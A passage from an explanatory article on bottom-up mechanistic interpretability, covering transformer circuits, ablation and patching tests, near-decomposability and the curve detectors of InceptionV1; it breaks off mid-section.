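# Bottom-up mechanistic interpretability: explaining neural networks from their smallest parts

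## What the programme tries to do, and the parts of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. An automatic training process finds values for the weights that make the network good at some task. Programmers choose the task and the shape of the network, but nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows, which the field aims to recover.

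Researchers differ on how much of a network's computation they hope to recover. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, aim for a complete specification, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, the informal code programmers use to sketch an algorithm. OpenAI, in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), states the same aim and concedes that the path from low-level details to complex behaviour is long. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, seek only a short algorithm that explains one model's decisions on one task, which can leave nearly all of the network unexplained.

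The bottom-up version of the programme starts with parts small enough to check rigorously. Chris Olah, who began it, described the plan in his 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* as understanding tiny portions of a network first, then extending that understanding to larger chunks.

### The comparison with a compiled program

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, a long run of machine instructions that a processor can execute but people can barely follow. Engineers who have only the binary sometimes work backwards to something like the source code. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines mechanistic interpretability by analogy with this process, and *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) likens a network's weights to compiled assembly instructions.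 Olah's note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) gives the fullest version of the analogy, matching the parts of a program to the parts of a network.

| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine that runs it | Architecture, the fixed layout of the network |
| Contents of memory while it runs | Activations, the numbers the network computes for one input |
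| Variable | A neuron, or a combination of neurons |
| Source code | None; researchers try to write it |

The weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change with each one. This is why the weights are worth studying. Nobody could test a language model on every possible text, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. But the weights, even when there are hundreds of billions of them, are a finite description of what the network does on all of those texts.

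A line of code such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. A reverse engineer has no variable names, and has to decide which stretches of memory form a variable before working out what each variable represents. A network's activations pose the same problem because they are one long list of unlabelled numbers. Olah describes dividing this list into pieces that can be understood separately as arguably the central task of the field.

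The comparison is too favourable to the programme in one respect. An engineer studying a binary knows that a readable version existed, because somebody wrote the source code. Training produces weights directly from an objective, with no source code in between. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) accordingly describes the existence of a human-understandable account as a belief that guides the field. That belief may be true for only some parts of a network.

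### One sentence through a transformer

The smallest part that most researchers study is the neuron. A neuron takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and applies a simple nonlinear function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice for f is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. An input excites the neuron if its weight is positive and inhibits it if its weight is negative. A layer is a group of neurons or other components that process the same input in parallel.

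Modern language models are transformers, which combine layers of neurons with a second kind of component, the attention head. For example, a language model given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" should continue with "basketball". In a December 2023 post, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind traced how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, completes such prompts for 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players.

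The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, but the stream itself does no processing. At any depth, the stream is the initial vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

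At the start, the stream at "Jordan" holds only the surname, and plenty of people share it. The model therefore has to bring in "Michael" from the position before, which is a job for attention heads. A head copies information from some positions to others. For position i its output is

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The matrices W_V and W_O fix which information the head picks up and in what form it adds that information to the stream. Where a head copies from and what it copies are therefore separate matters, and researchers can study them separately. In Pythia, heads in the first two layers (layers 0 and 1, since the numbering starts at zero) gather the parts of the name at its last token.

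The next parts are the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons. An MLP layer reads the stream at each position separately, passes what it reads through its neurons and adds the output back to the stream. In the athlete prompts, MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a representation of the person. A simple linear readout of the stream recovers the sport poorly before these layers, but is right about 90% of the time after layer 6. Google DeepMind's researchers identified the layers that perform this lookup, but made little progress in explaining how the neurons inside them do it. This is a sizeable gap because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

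The sport is now available at "Jordan", but the model has to make its prediction at "of". A few later heads copy the sport across. The most important is head 20 of layer 16 (L16H20), which copies it from the last token of the name to the last token of the prompt. L16H20 also adds a version of the sport to the stream at the name, and heads in later layers, such as L21H9, copy it from there. Finally, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream at "of" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and "basketball" gets the highest score.

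### Features, circuits and ways to test them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, or in the simplest case a single neuron. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines at a particular angle.

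A feature is hard to define precisely. If it must be a property that people can name, then a network cannot have features that people don't understand, which seems too strict. If any function of the input counts, then an arbitrary mixture of "car" and "cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, and admits that this is fuzzy. Individual neurons often don't correspond to single features. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons.

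A circuit is a set of components and the weighted connections through which they carry out a computation. For example, a car-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 has weights that pick up windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what changes. When the team at Google DeepMind replaced the output of all attention heads from layer 2 onwards with averages, the model was only slightly less accurate at looking up an athlete's sport, which suggests that those heads play little part in the lookup.

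Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. To find the heads that pass on the sport, the researchers took each head's activation from a prompt about, say, a baseball player, inserted it into the run on a basketball player, and measured how far the logits moved from basketball towards baseball. They inserted it only along the direct path from the head to the output, to exclude effects that passed through later components.

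Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reproduces what the network does. The same team built a small readout from the weights of L16H20 and the unembedding, and used it in place of everything the model does with the athlete's name from layer 16 onwards. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%.

The score is high, but the test was narrow. The readout had only three sports to choose between, and the researchers had picked athletes for whom the model already gave the right sport more than 50% probability. Ablation and patching results also call for caution more generally. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that later components can partly make up for an ablated one, to a degree that varies from input to input. Ablating an important component may therefore have only a small effect. Patching results vary with the replacement input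 and the measure used. Even a large, reliable effect shows only that a component matters to the behaviour, since several accounts of what it does may predict the same effect.

### The method, step by step

With this vocabulary, the bottom-up method comes down to five steps.

1. Choose the units. These may be neurons, attention heads, learned features or pieces of a weight matrix. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice as a hypothesis, because a method that returns neat results at one level doesn't prove that the network organises its computation at that level.
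2. Explain each unit: which inputs activate it, and what its activation does to later parts of the network.
3. Explain the connections. Once researchers know what the units at both ends stand for, a weight becomes readable. A strong positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector makes sense in a way that the bare number does not.
4. Test the explanation by intervention. A researcher who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen after a change to its weights. OpenAI's researchers tested a small circuit that picks the matching quotation mark at the end of a string in Python code. The circuit still worked when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the circuit's few connections.
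5. Join the results into accounts of larger parts of the network, and in the end of the whole.

Researchers seldom follow these steps strictly in order. A failed test at step 4 often means that the units were wrong and the researcher has to go back to step 1. Most of the programme's promise lies in step 5, which depends on a conjecture in *Zoom In* that, with enough effort, statements about a model's behaviour could be broken down into statements about circuits. In support of this, *Zoom In* argues that claims about small circuits could serve as a foundation for the rest because they can be refuted in a way that claims about a whole network rarely can.

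### Bottom-up and top-down

Top-down work starts with a behaviour or a concept, such as honesty, and looks for where the network represents it. Bereska and Gavves include two families of methods in this category, probing and representation engineering. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input. Representation engineering changes the representation of a concept to steer the model. *UniCog* (2026), which looks for the internal counterparts of different cognitive abilities, is a recent example of top-down work. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the bottom-up and top-down approaches to an old division in neuroscience, between explaining thought by individual cells and their connections and explaining it by patterns of activity across populations of cells.

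The athlete study lets us compare probing with reading the weights on the same question. For much of the project, the researchers at Google DeepMind used a probe trained on the residual stream at the last token of the name, and by layer 6 the sport could be predicted with good accuracy. This was fast and helped them find where to look. But a probe alone doesn't show how the information about the sport got there or whether any later layer uses it, and networks often carry information that plays no part in the behaviour under study. Reading the sport from L16H20's weights took far more analysis, but it needed no training data and showed the route by which the information reaches the output.

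Sun and Toneva distinguish top-down from bottom-up studies differently. In their account, a top-down study proposes a candidate algorithm for a task and then tries to match it to the network, while a bottom-up study isolates a circuit and then interprets it. They argue that top-down studies rely on guessing candidates, that a complex task may have no plausible candidate, and that even a good match doesn't guarantee that the network runs the algorithm. They add that interpreting a circuit usually takes a great deal of manual work.

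In practice the two mix. The athlete study started from a behaviour, the recall of sports, but still calls its approach bottom-up. The label is reasonable because the study explains the behaviour in terms of particular heads and layers.

### Where the programme came from

Olah began trying to explain individual neurons in image classifiers by their weights in 2018, and his colleagues Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata extended the work to more neurons and to larger circuits. In March 2020 the group, then at OpenAI, published *Zoom In* in the online journal Distill. It opened a series of articles, Distill's *Thread: Circuits* (2020), which ran until April 2021. The plan was to go through the roughly 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1 one at a time and try to understand each neuron and its connections. In December 2021, Olah and a new group at the AI company Anthropic turned to language models with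 *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They again started small, with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP layers, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers. They left out the MLP layers partly because they had had much less success in understanding them. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* has since extended the work from these toy models to the company's commercial ones, although several laboratories have meanwhile become less committed to explaining a network completely.

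## Why researchers start with the smallest parts

Most people who want to understand neural networks care about the behaviour of the whole network, such as whether a language model will deceive its users. A single neuron is only distantly related to such behaviour. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the field's long-term aims, Olah (2023) admits that starting with such small parts is in many ways "a very strange decision". The main argument for doing so is that researchers can check claims about small parts.

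### Claims that can turn out to be false

Whole networks are so complicated that researchers struggle to make reliably true claims about their behaviour, or even claims precise enough to test. Olah and colleagues suggested in *Zoom In* that this is why people often judged an interpretability method by its usefulness rather than by whether its explanations were true. An explanation of a circuit of a few neurons is easier to check, because researchers can test it by editing the weights.

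For the smallest circuits, such claims become questions of mathematics. Take an invented car detector with the activation

a = ReLU(2w + v − 2)

where w is the activation of a wheel detector and v that of a window detector, both between 0 and 1. Without wheels, the sum in brackets is at most −1. Without windows, it is at most 0. The neuron therefore activates only if both detectors do, and this is true of every possible image, including images that nobody has tried. The proof does assume that the wheel detector really detects wheels. When a listener raised this kind of worry at his 2023 talk, Olah answered that researchers can explain the earlier detectors in the same way, going back layer by layer to the input if necessary, though this takes a lot of work.

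This rigour limits scope, since a proof about one car detector reveals little about the network as a whole. Olah and colleagues nevertheless hoped that circuits could become an "epistemic foundation for interpretability". In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah explains that he means a fallback. Mathematicians seldom work directly from axioms, and programmers seldom write machine instructions, but both can go down to that level to check a claim they doubt. Olah gives a practical reason for this in *Interpretability*, which he wrote for a 2021 Open Philanthropy funding call. He worries that research that never returns to circuits may become "untethered" and describe things the model doesn't do.

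### Plausible stories

In Olah's experience, a researcher who starts with a reasonable guess about a network will usually find evidence for it, even if the guess is wrong. His example is an image classifier that learns to recognise dogs and has a dog head detector in one of its layers. The layer just before has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very accurately. A probe trained on this earlier layer will therefore appear to find a dog head detector, though the layer doesn't have one. The researcher could see from the weights that the network only combines these features in the next layer.

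A top-down search also misses features that researchers don't expect. For example, some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth areas on the other. These neurons, which Olah and colleagues call high-low frequency detectors, seem to help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues did not anticipate them and were confused by them at first, so they would have had no reason to look for them in a top-down study.

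Working from the bottom up still requires assumptions, as *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) points out. *Zoom In* assumes that features are the basic units of a network and that they correspond to directions. If that is wrong, careful work on individual features could mislead researchers just as a probe can.

### Motifs and universality

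Explaining a network neuron by neuron is slow, so researchers need findings they can reuse. Motifs, a term borrowed from systems biology for patterns that recur in many circuits, may provide some. For example, InceptionV1 has curve detectors for many different angles, and the weights that build them rotate with the angle. A researcher who understands one of these circuits therefore understands most of the others. This motif is called equivariance, and Olah estimated that it can simplify circuits in early vision by a factor of up to 50.

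Olah and colleagues call another motif "unioning over cases." InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways that run through three layers and inhibit each other. It then combines the pathways in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, but that researchers would first need to understand many circuits.

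Universality is the more ambitious claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Researchers already agreed that the first layer of an image model learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with different architectures. They also found some of the same low-level features in models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of the usual ImageNet.

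"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" described its evidence that similar features and circuits form in different networks as anecdotal. Earlier studies had found neurons in different networks with highly correlated activations, but correlated neurons can detect different things. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be correlated because dogs have fur. A proper test would match features across several layers of several models, then show that similar weights connect them in each model.

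Olah put the claim more strongly in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, saying that networks were "literally learning the same weights". The same interview also describes CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. CLIP's early layers were much like those of other image models, but its late layers had abstract neurons unlike any that Olah's team had seen before, including one that responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the word "banana". Universality may therefore hold for simple visual features but fail for more sophisticated ones, which matter most for safety.

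*Zoom In* treats universality as helpful but not essential. If it is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it across models. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

### Practice before scale

The largest circuit that researchers had carefully reverse engineered by 2021 had about 50,000 weights. The largest language models had hundreds of billions, which is millions of times as many. Olah called scale the main weakness of the circuits approach.

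In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano responded to the same funding call by arguing that people should mostly stop worrying about whether methods scale for the time being. He argued that the field had hardly any cases in which somebody deeply understood what part of a network was doing, most of them from low-level vision, and no stock of good methods whose only problem was failing to scale.

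Christiano gave two main reasons to expect that work on small cases would eventually extend to large models. In the worst case, developers could automate the literal steps a person takes to understand a circuit, which he thought would probably be practical for even the largest models. He also expected researchers to learn from each small case how to do the next one better, until they knew enough to write an algorithm that scales. He added that if computing power turned out to be the only obstacle, interpretability would be one of the easier areas of machine learning and would progress very quickly.

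He also said he would change his mind if researchers came to understand many small circuits well, but the work got no easier and nobody learned anything general. Without such a condition, "start small" could excuse any amount of slow progress. His standard for understanding was demanding. Researchers should be able to replace a piece of the network with an algorithm they wrote themselves, without making the network worse. An early attempt with curve detectors had recovered only about half of the loss.

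Christiano saw a risk in moving to large models too soon. As models grow, their most interpretable parts may get easier to understand while their least interpretable parts get harder. A researcher who picks whatever is easiest to explain could then report steady progress while falling behind on the parts that matter. But Christiano said that he had almost no first-hand experience of interpretability research, and that Olah, who had plenty, was more doubtful about very small models.

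### What the argument assumes

None of this helps with whole networks unless they divide into parts that people can understand and that interact weakly, or at least simply. The explanations of those parts also have to stay accurate when researchers combine them, which is a serious worry because small errors can add up.

Olah concedes that the argument depends heavily on the assumption that people can understand every feature. Christiano suspected that many neurons would be complicated messes of unfamiliar concepts, and that a person could grasp only one aspect of such a neuron at a time. He admitted, though, that the neurons studied so far had been simpler than he would have predicted.

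The assumption about weak interactions is older than the study of neural networks. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a well-insulated building. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, while thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Heat flows according to

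dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where Tᵢ is the temperature of cubicle i and rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of difference. For two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each, the rates per hour might be:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large numbers all lie in blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small ε. If the cubicles start at 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees, then after two hours the 10-degree gap within each room has shrunk to about 0.2 degrees, but the 20-degree gap between the rooms' averages is still about 19.2 degrees. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the other. In the long run, it depends on the other room only through that room's average temperature, so one thermometer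 per room is enough.

A neural network would be nearly decomposable in a comparable sense if its components fell into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. A researcher could then explain one group and summarise the rest in a few numbers. Strong connections between groups would matter little if they carried something simple, such as "there is a wheel here". The comparison is loose because Simon was describing systems that settle down over time, while a network processes its input in a fixed number of steps. Neural networks are also nonlinear by design, and *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on his essay, notes that nonlinearity makes the influences of connected subsystems harder to separate.

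Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were a tiny minority of all conceivable systems but common in nature. He explained this with the example of two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts, and who lose any unfinished assembly when they are interrupted. One puts the whole watch together in a single run, while the other builds stable units of ten parts and then combines them. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. By the same reasoning, evolution favours organisms made of stable subassemblies.

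This may not carry over to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together rather than assembling finished parts. Olah has speculated that networks may need to form simple circuits before they can form complex ones, which would make them more like Simon's watches.

Some direct evidence comes from image models with branches, which are parallel sections that their designers built in. Related neurons tend to gather in the same branch. In InceptionV1, one branch specialises in colour and another in three-dimensional shape. Olah reports that a similar grouping shows up in the connection strengths of models without branches. But the pattern fades in later layers, and as of 2023 nobody had seen it in language models. Olah attributes this to superposition, because a network that has to overlap features does best to overlap unrelated ones, which would hide any grouping. He may be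 right, but the assumption still has less support in language models, which are the models researchers most want to understand.

Simon acknowledged that people might be biased toward finding hierarchy, because complex systems without it may largely "escape our observation and our understanding". Similarly, researchers who find tidy circuits may be missing the less tidy parts of a network.

### Would the small parts explain the large ones?

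Even if researchers could describe every part completely, they might not understand the whole. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) made the classic version of this objection about the sciences in general. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore work out everything else from those laws. He argued that each level of complexity has its own regularities and that scientists need new concepts to describe them, so "psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry."

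One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip. The nitrogen slips through to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second, so the molecule has no lasting orientation. Hydrogen phosphide, a heavier molecule, flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so chemists can call it left-handed or right-handed. The same laws govern all three molecules, but the idea of a fixed orientation, which makes little sense for ammonia, is indispensable for describing sugar. Superconductivity shows how hard it is to find such concepts by working up from the laws, since physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did.

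*Representation Engineering* (2023) applies this argument to mechanistic interpretability. It holds that work on neurons and circuits alone cannot capture emergent phenomena, which it defines as absent from the parts. It proposes that researchers also study large-scale representations directly and build "staircases" between the two approaches. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) adds that top-down methods can already change how a model handles a high-level concept without anyone understanding the circuits underneath.

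Anderson's argument applies to only part of the bottom-up programme. He thought explaining a large system by its parts could be very fruitful, and pointed to what biology had gained from the chemistry of genes. *Zoom In* describes a hope for this kind of explanation, in which statements about behaviour can be broken down into statements about circuits. His doubts apply when researchers work in the opposite direction, combining explanations of small parts and expecting to understand the whole.

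Olah largely agrees that this needs new concepts. He expects much of the interesting work to be building abstractions on top of circuits, and asks whether networks contain anything like a heart or a respiratory system. *Interpretability Dreams*, which he describes as extremely speculative, suggests where such structure might come from. Features often form families whose members differ in one variable, such as angle or size, and the circuits behind them vary in the same orderly way. A model with millions of features could then be as manageable as a large database whose entries follow a pattern. There are hints of this in language models too, where Anthropic's researchers found neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language. Features might also group into something like brain regions, as they do in the branches of image models.

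He also looks for links between small circuits and facts about the whole model. The best example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. When these heads form during training, they cause a visible bump in the model's prediction-error curve. They probably also explain a bump that other researchers had already noticed when comparing models of different sizes. A theory of small parts could show where a large-scale law breaks down, much as molecular physics explains why the ideal gas law fails when a gas condenses. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the explanation for the second bump came after the observation.

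If researchers don't find larger structure, Olah's alternative is to have other AI systems do the interpreting. He thinks this may be necessary, although it raises the question of whether people can trust those systems. He thinks both approaches first require a solution to superposition.

### Three games on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tested how much researchers can understand about a system when they have complete access to its smallest parts. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip at every level. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of the unit that does arithmetic.

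Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors exactly. They ran the start of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour and each switch of a transistor as the firing of a neuron.

| Analysis | Result | What the design of the chip shows |
|---|---|---|
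| Force each transistor permanently on and see whether the game starts | 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 1,565 made no difference and 186 stopped only one game | The 186 do simple jobs such as addition and have no special connection with any game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors tracked brightness closely | The examples examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
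| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Use past activity to infer which regions influence which | Some correct links between regions | The method also missed real links |
| Reduce the activity of all transistors to six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | This reveals little about how the chip processes instructions |

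Each method found real structure, but none led to the hierarchy of gates, adders and registers that engineering students learn. The first row should worry interpretability researchers most, because forcing transistors on closely resembles ablation. A naive reader of the results would have concluded that certain transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

The usual reply is that neural networks are far easier to study than brains. Olah lists the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. Researchers can record every neuron without noise on millions of inputs, and return to the same neurons as often as they like. They know where every connection goes and how strong it is. They can also change any weight or activation by an exact amount and run the network again.

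This answers only part of the objection, because Jonas and Kording had nearly all of these advantages too. They knew the complete wiring, their simulation had no noise, and they could intervene on any transistor. Unlimited access makes it much easier to test a hypothesis about how a system works, but researchers still have to come up with the hypothesis.

Their own suggestions for what would have helped are more useful. One is to isolate a single computation, for instance by controlling which instructions the chip runs while transistors are disabled. Interpretability researchers can do something similar by carefully choosing the network's inputs. Another suggestion is better theory, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for them. This is harder with a neural network, because nobody wrote a list of what it contains.

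The chip also shows that the smallest part may be the wrong unit to study. A single transistor does much the same thing wherever it sits, and its purpose becomes clear only at the level of the gate or the adder. Christiano used the same comparison when he warned that neurons in powerful systems might have no meaning of their own. Some neurons clearly do, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, but researchers have to examine a neuron closely to find out whether it has one.

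## How a single component is explained

Researchers have thoroughly explained only a few components, from the weights that build them to how later layers use them. Two examples are a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves, and an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, that makes the model less likely to repeat words.

### Seven tests of a curve detector

Ten neurons in layer 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, activate on curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. This does not prove that the neurons detect curves, because they might respond to something that usually comes with curves, or to several things including curves. Olah and colleagues addressed this doubt with seven lines of evidence. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) covers the first four in detail, mostly for neuron 3b:379.

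The first is feature visualisation, in which an optimisation process adjusts the pixels of an image until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so a curve in it can't merely have appeared alongside the real cause. For curve detectors the process always produces curves, even when researchers reward it for producing varied images. This makes it unlikely that a second kind of stimulus activates the neuron equally strongly. But the process only finds images that produce extreme activations, and a neuron could behave quite differently at lower ones.

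Real images can help show whether a neuron has a second function. The neuron 3b:379 activates in about 11% of cases across the ImageNet photographs. Cammarata and colleagues sampled images from the neuron's whole range of activations, including images that inhibit it. The highest activations came from clear curves in the preferred orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines, and the most negative ones from curves more than 45 degrees off. Cammarata also sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and his labels matched them well. If the neuron has a second function, it must be rare.

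Photographs seldom contain clean curves, and nobody has labelled the angle and radius of those that do appear, so the third test uses drawings. Some simple drawn curves pushed 3b:379 to 24 standard deviations above its average activation, and colour and brightness made little difference. The researchers also drew corners to test whether the neuron responds to any shape with the right orientation. It did respond to corners, but more strongly the rounder they were. However, barely visible changes in a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the neuron detects curves rather unreliably.

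The fourth test is to rotate a photograph that activates one detector. As the photograph turns, that detector's activation fades and the next detector's rises. This rules out the possibility that the ten neurons detect unrelated things that happen to be curved. The family has gaps at some angles, though neurons that respond to two orientations partly fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports using a sparse autoencoder to find more curve detectors in these gaps, which studying the neurons one at a time had not revealed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few learned features.

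All of these tests treat the neuron as a black box. The fifth looks at the weights that build it. The detectors in 3b draw mainly on line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The connection from one early curve detector to a full one is a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. If both prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid themselves form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The full detector thus adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. Early detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it at all of these points. (The grid is a slight simplification, because it merges two successive steps and ignores a ReLU between them.)

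This makes it hard to argue that the response to curves is an accident of the test images, since the weights are the same for every image. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second mechanism that would make the neuron respond to something else, but they found many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand.

The sixth test examines the neurons that take input from the curve detectors. These include detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and they use the curve detectors as expected. This shows that the network uses the information about curves, which a probe could not have shown.

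### Setting the weights by hand

For the seventh test, researchers wrote a curve detector by hand. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the work in his *Alignment Newsletter*, wrote that the person who set these weights did so without looking at the original network. Edge filters combine into rough line detectors, which combine into detectors for lines and early curves, and then into detectors for full curves. Most of the roughly 50,000 weights are rotated copies of one another.

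*Curve Circuits* (2021) compared the handmade curve detectors with the originals on drawn curves, and found that the handmade ones approximate the originals across a range of radii and orientations. Shah adds that the handmade detectors, unlike the originals, don't cope well with different colours and textures. This may partly explain why, by Christiano's account, an early attempt to put such detectors into the network recovered only about half of the loss. The missing robustness could come from the small weights that nobody had explained or from some larger mechanism that the researchers left out, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

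A handwritten network that works is weak evidence about a learned one unless the two also behave alike. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), researchers asked OpenAI's model Astra to write every weight of a network that classifies handwritten digits, in a single reply, without tools and without seeing the images. Astra designed a first layer that detects ink in various regions and a second that compares the result with several imagined versions of each digit. The resulting networks did far better than chance, but worse than the 82.0% achieved by simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit, and the 96.7% achieved by training. Astra could do this from a general idea of what digits look like, without knowing how a trained network recognises them. A person could likewise write a curve detector from a general idea of curves. The handmade circuit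 is therefore informative because it closely matches the learned one on drawn curves, and its failures with colour and texture count against the explanation.

Cammarata and colleagues expected the study to take a week, but it took months. They understood the basics at first glance, from optimised images and examples, and spent the rest of the time checking whether that first impression was right.

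### Why the strongest examples can mislead

Looking at the inputs that activate a component most is the quickest way to guess what it does, but the guess can be wrong. Many of these images for neuron 3b:379 show clocks, but the neuron responds to the curves in them. Cammarata and colleagues found this by multiplying the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379. Before the ReLU, the neuron's value is the sum of these products plus a constant, so the products show exactly which earlier neurons were responsible. Olah gives a similar example from a later layer, where photographs of dogs strongly activate neuron 4b:409. The photographs don't show whether it detects heads, snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. The optimised image shows a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggests that it detects heads.

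Researchers call this kind of convincing but false impression an interpretability illusion. The term comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who studied an early Google language model. They found that the sentences that most activated a neuron could suggest one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different concept in another. Each collection contains only a narrow range of the sentences people could write, so a pattern among the neuron's top examples may reflect the collection as much as the neuron.

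Controlled stimuli can also mislead. When tested on drawn curves, neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Real images suggest a simpler description, because the neuron responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

Top examples also leave out weak activations, which are far more common than strong ones. In 3b:379, strong activations are so rare that they can't even be seen on an ordinary plot of how often each value occurs. If weak activations had an unrelated cause, "curve detector" would describe only a small part of what the neuron passes on. But a raw count of cases exaggerates their importance, because a weak activation has less effect on later neurons. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation value a by its probability p(a), which gives its contribution to the neuron's average output:

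contribution = a × p(a)

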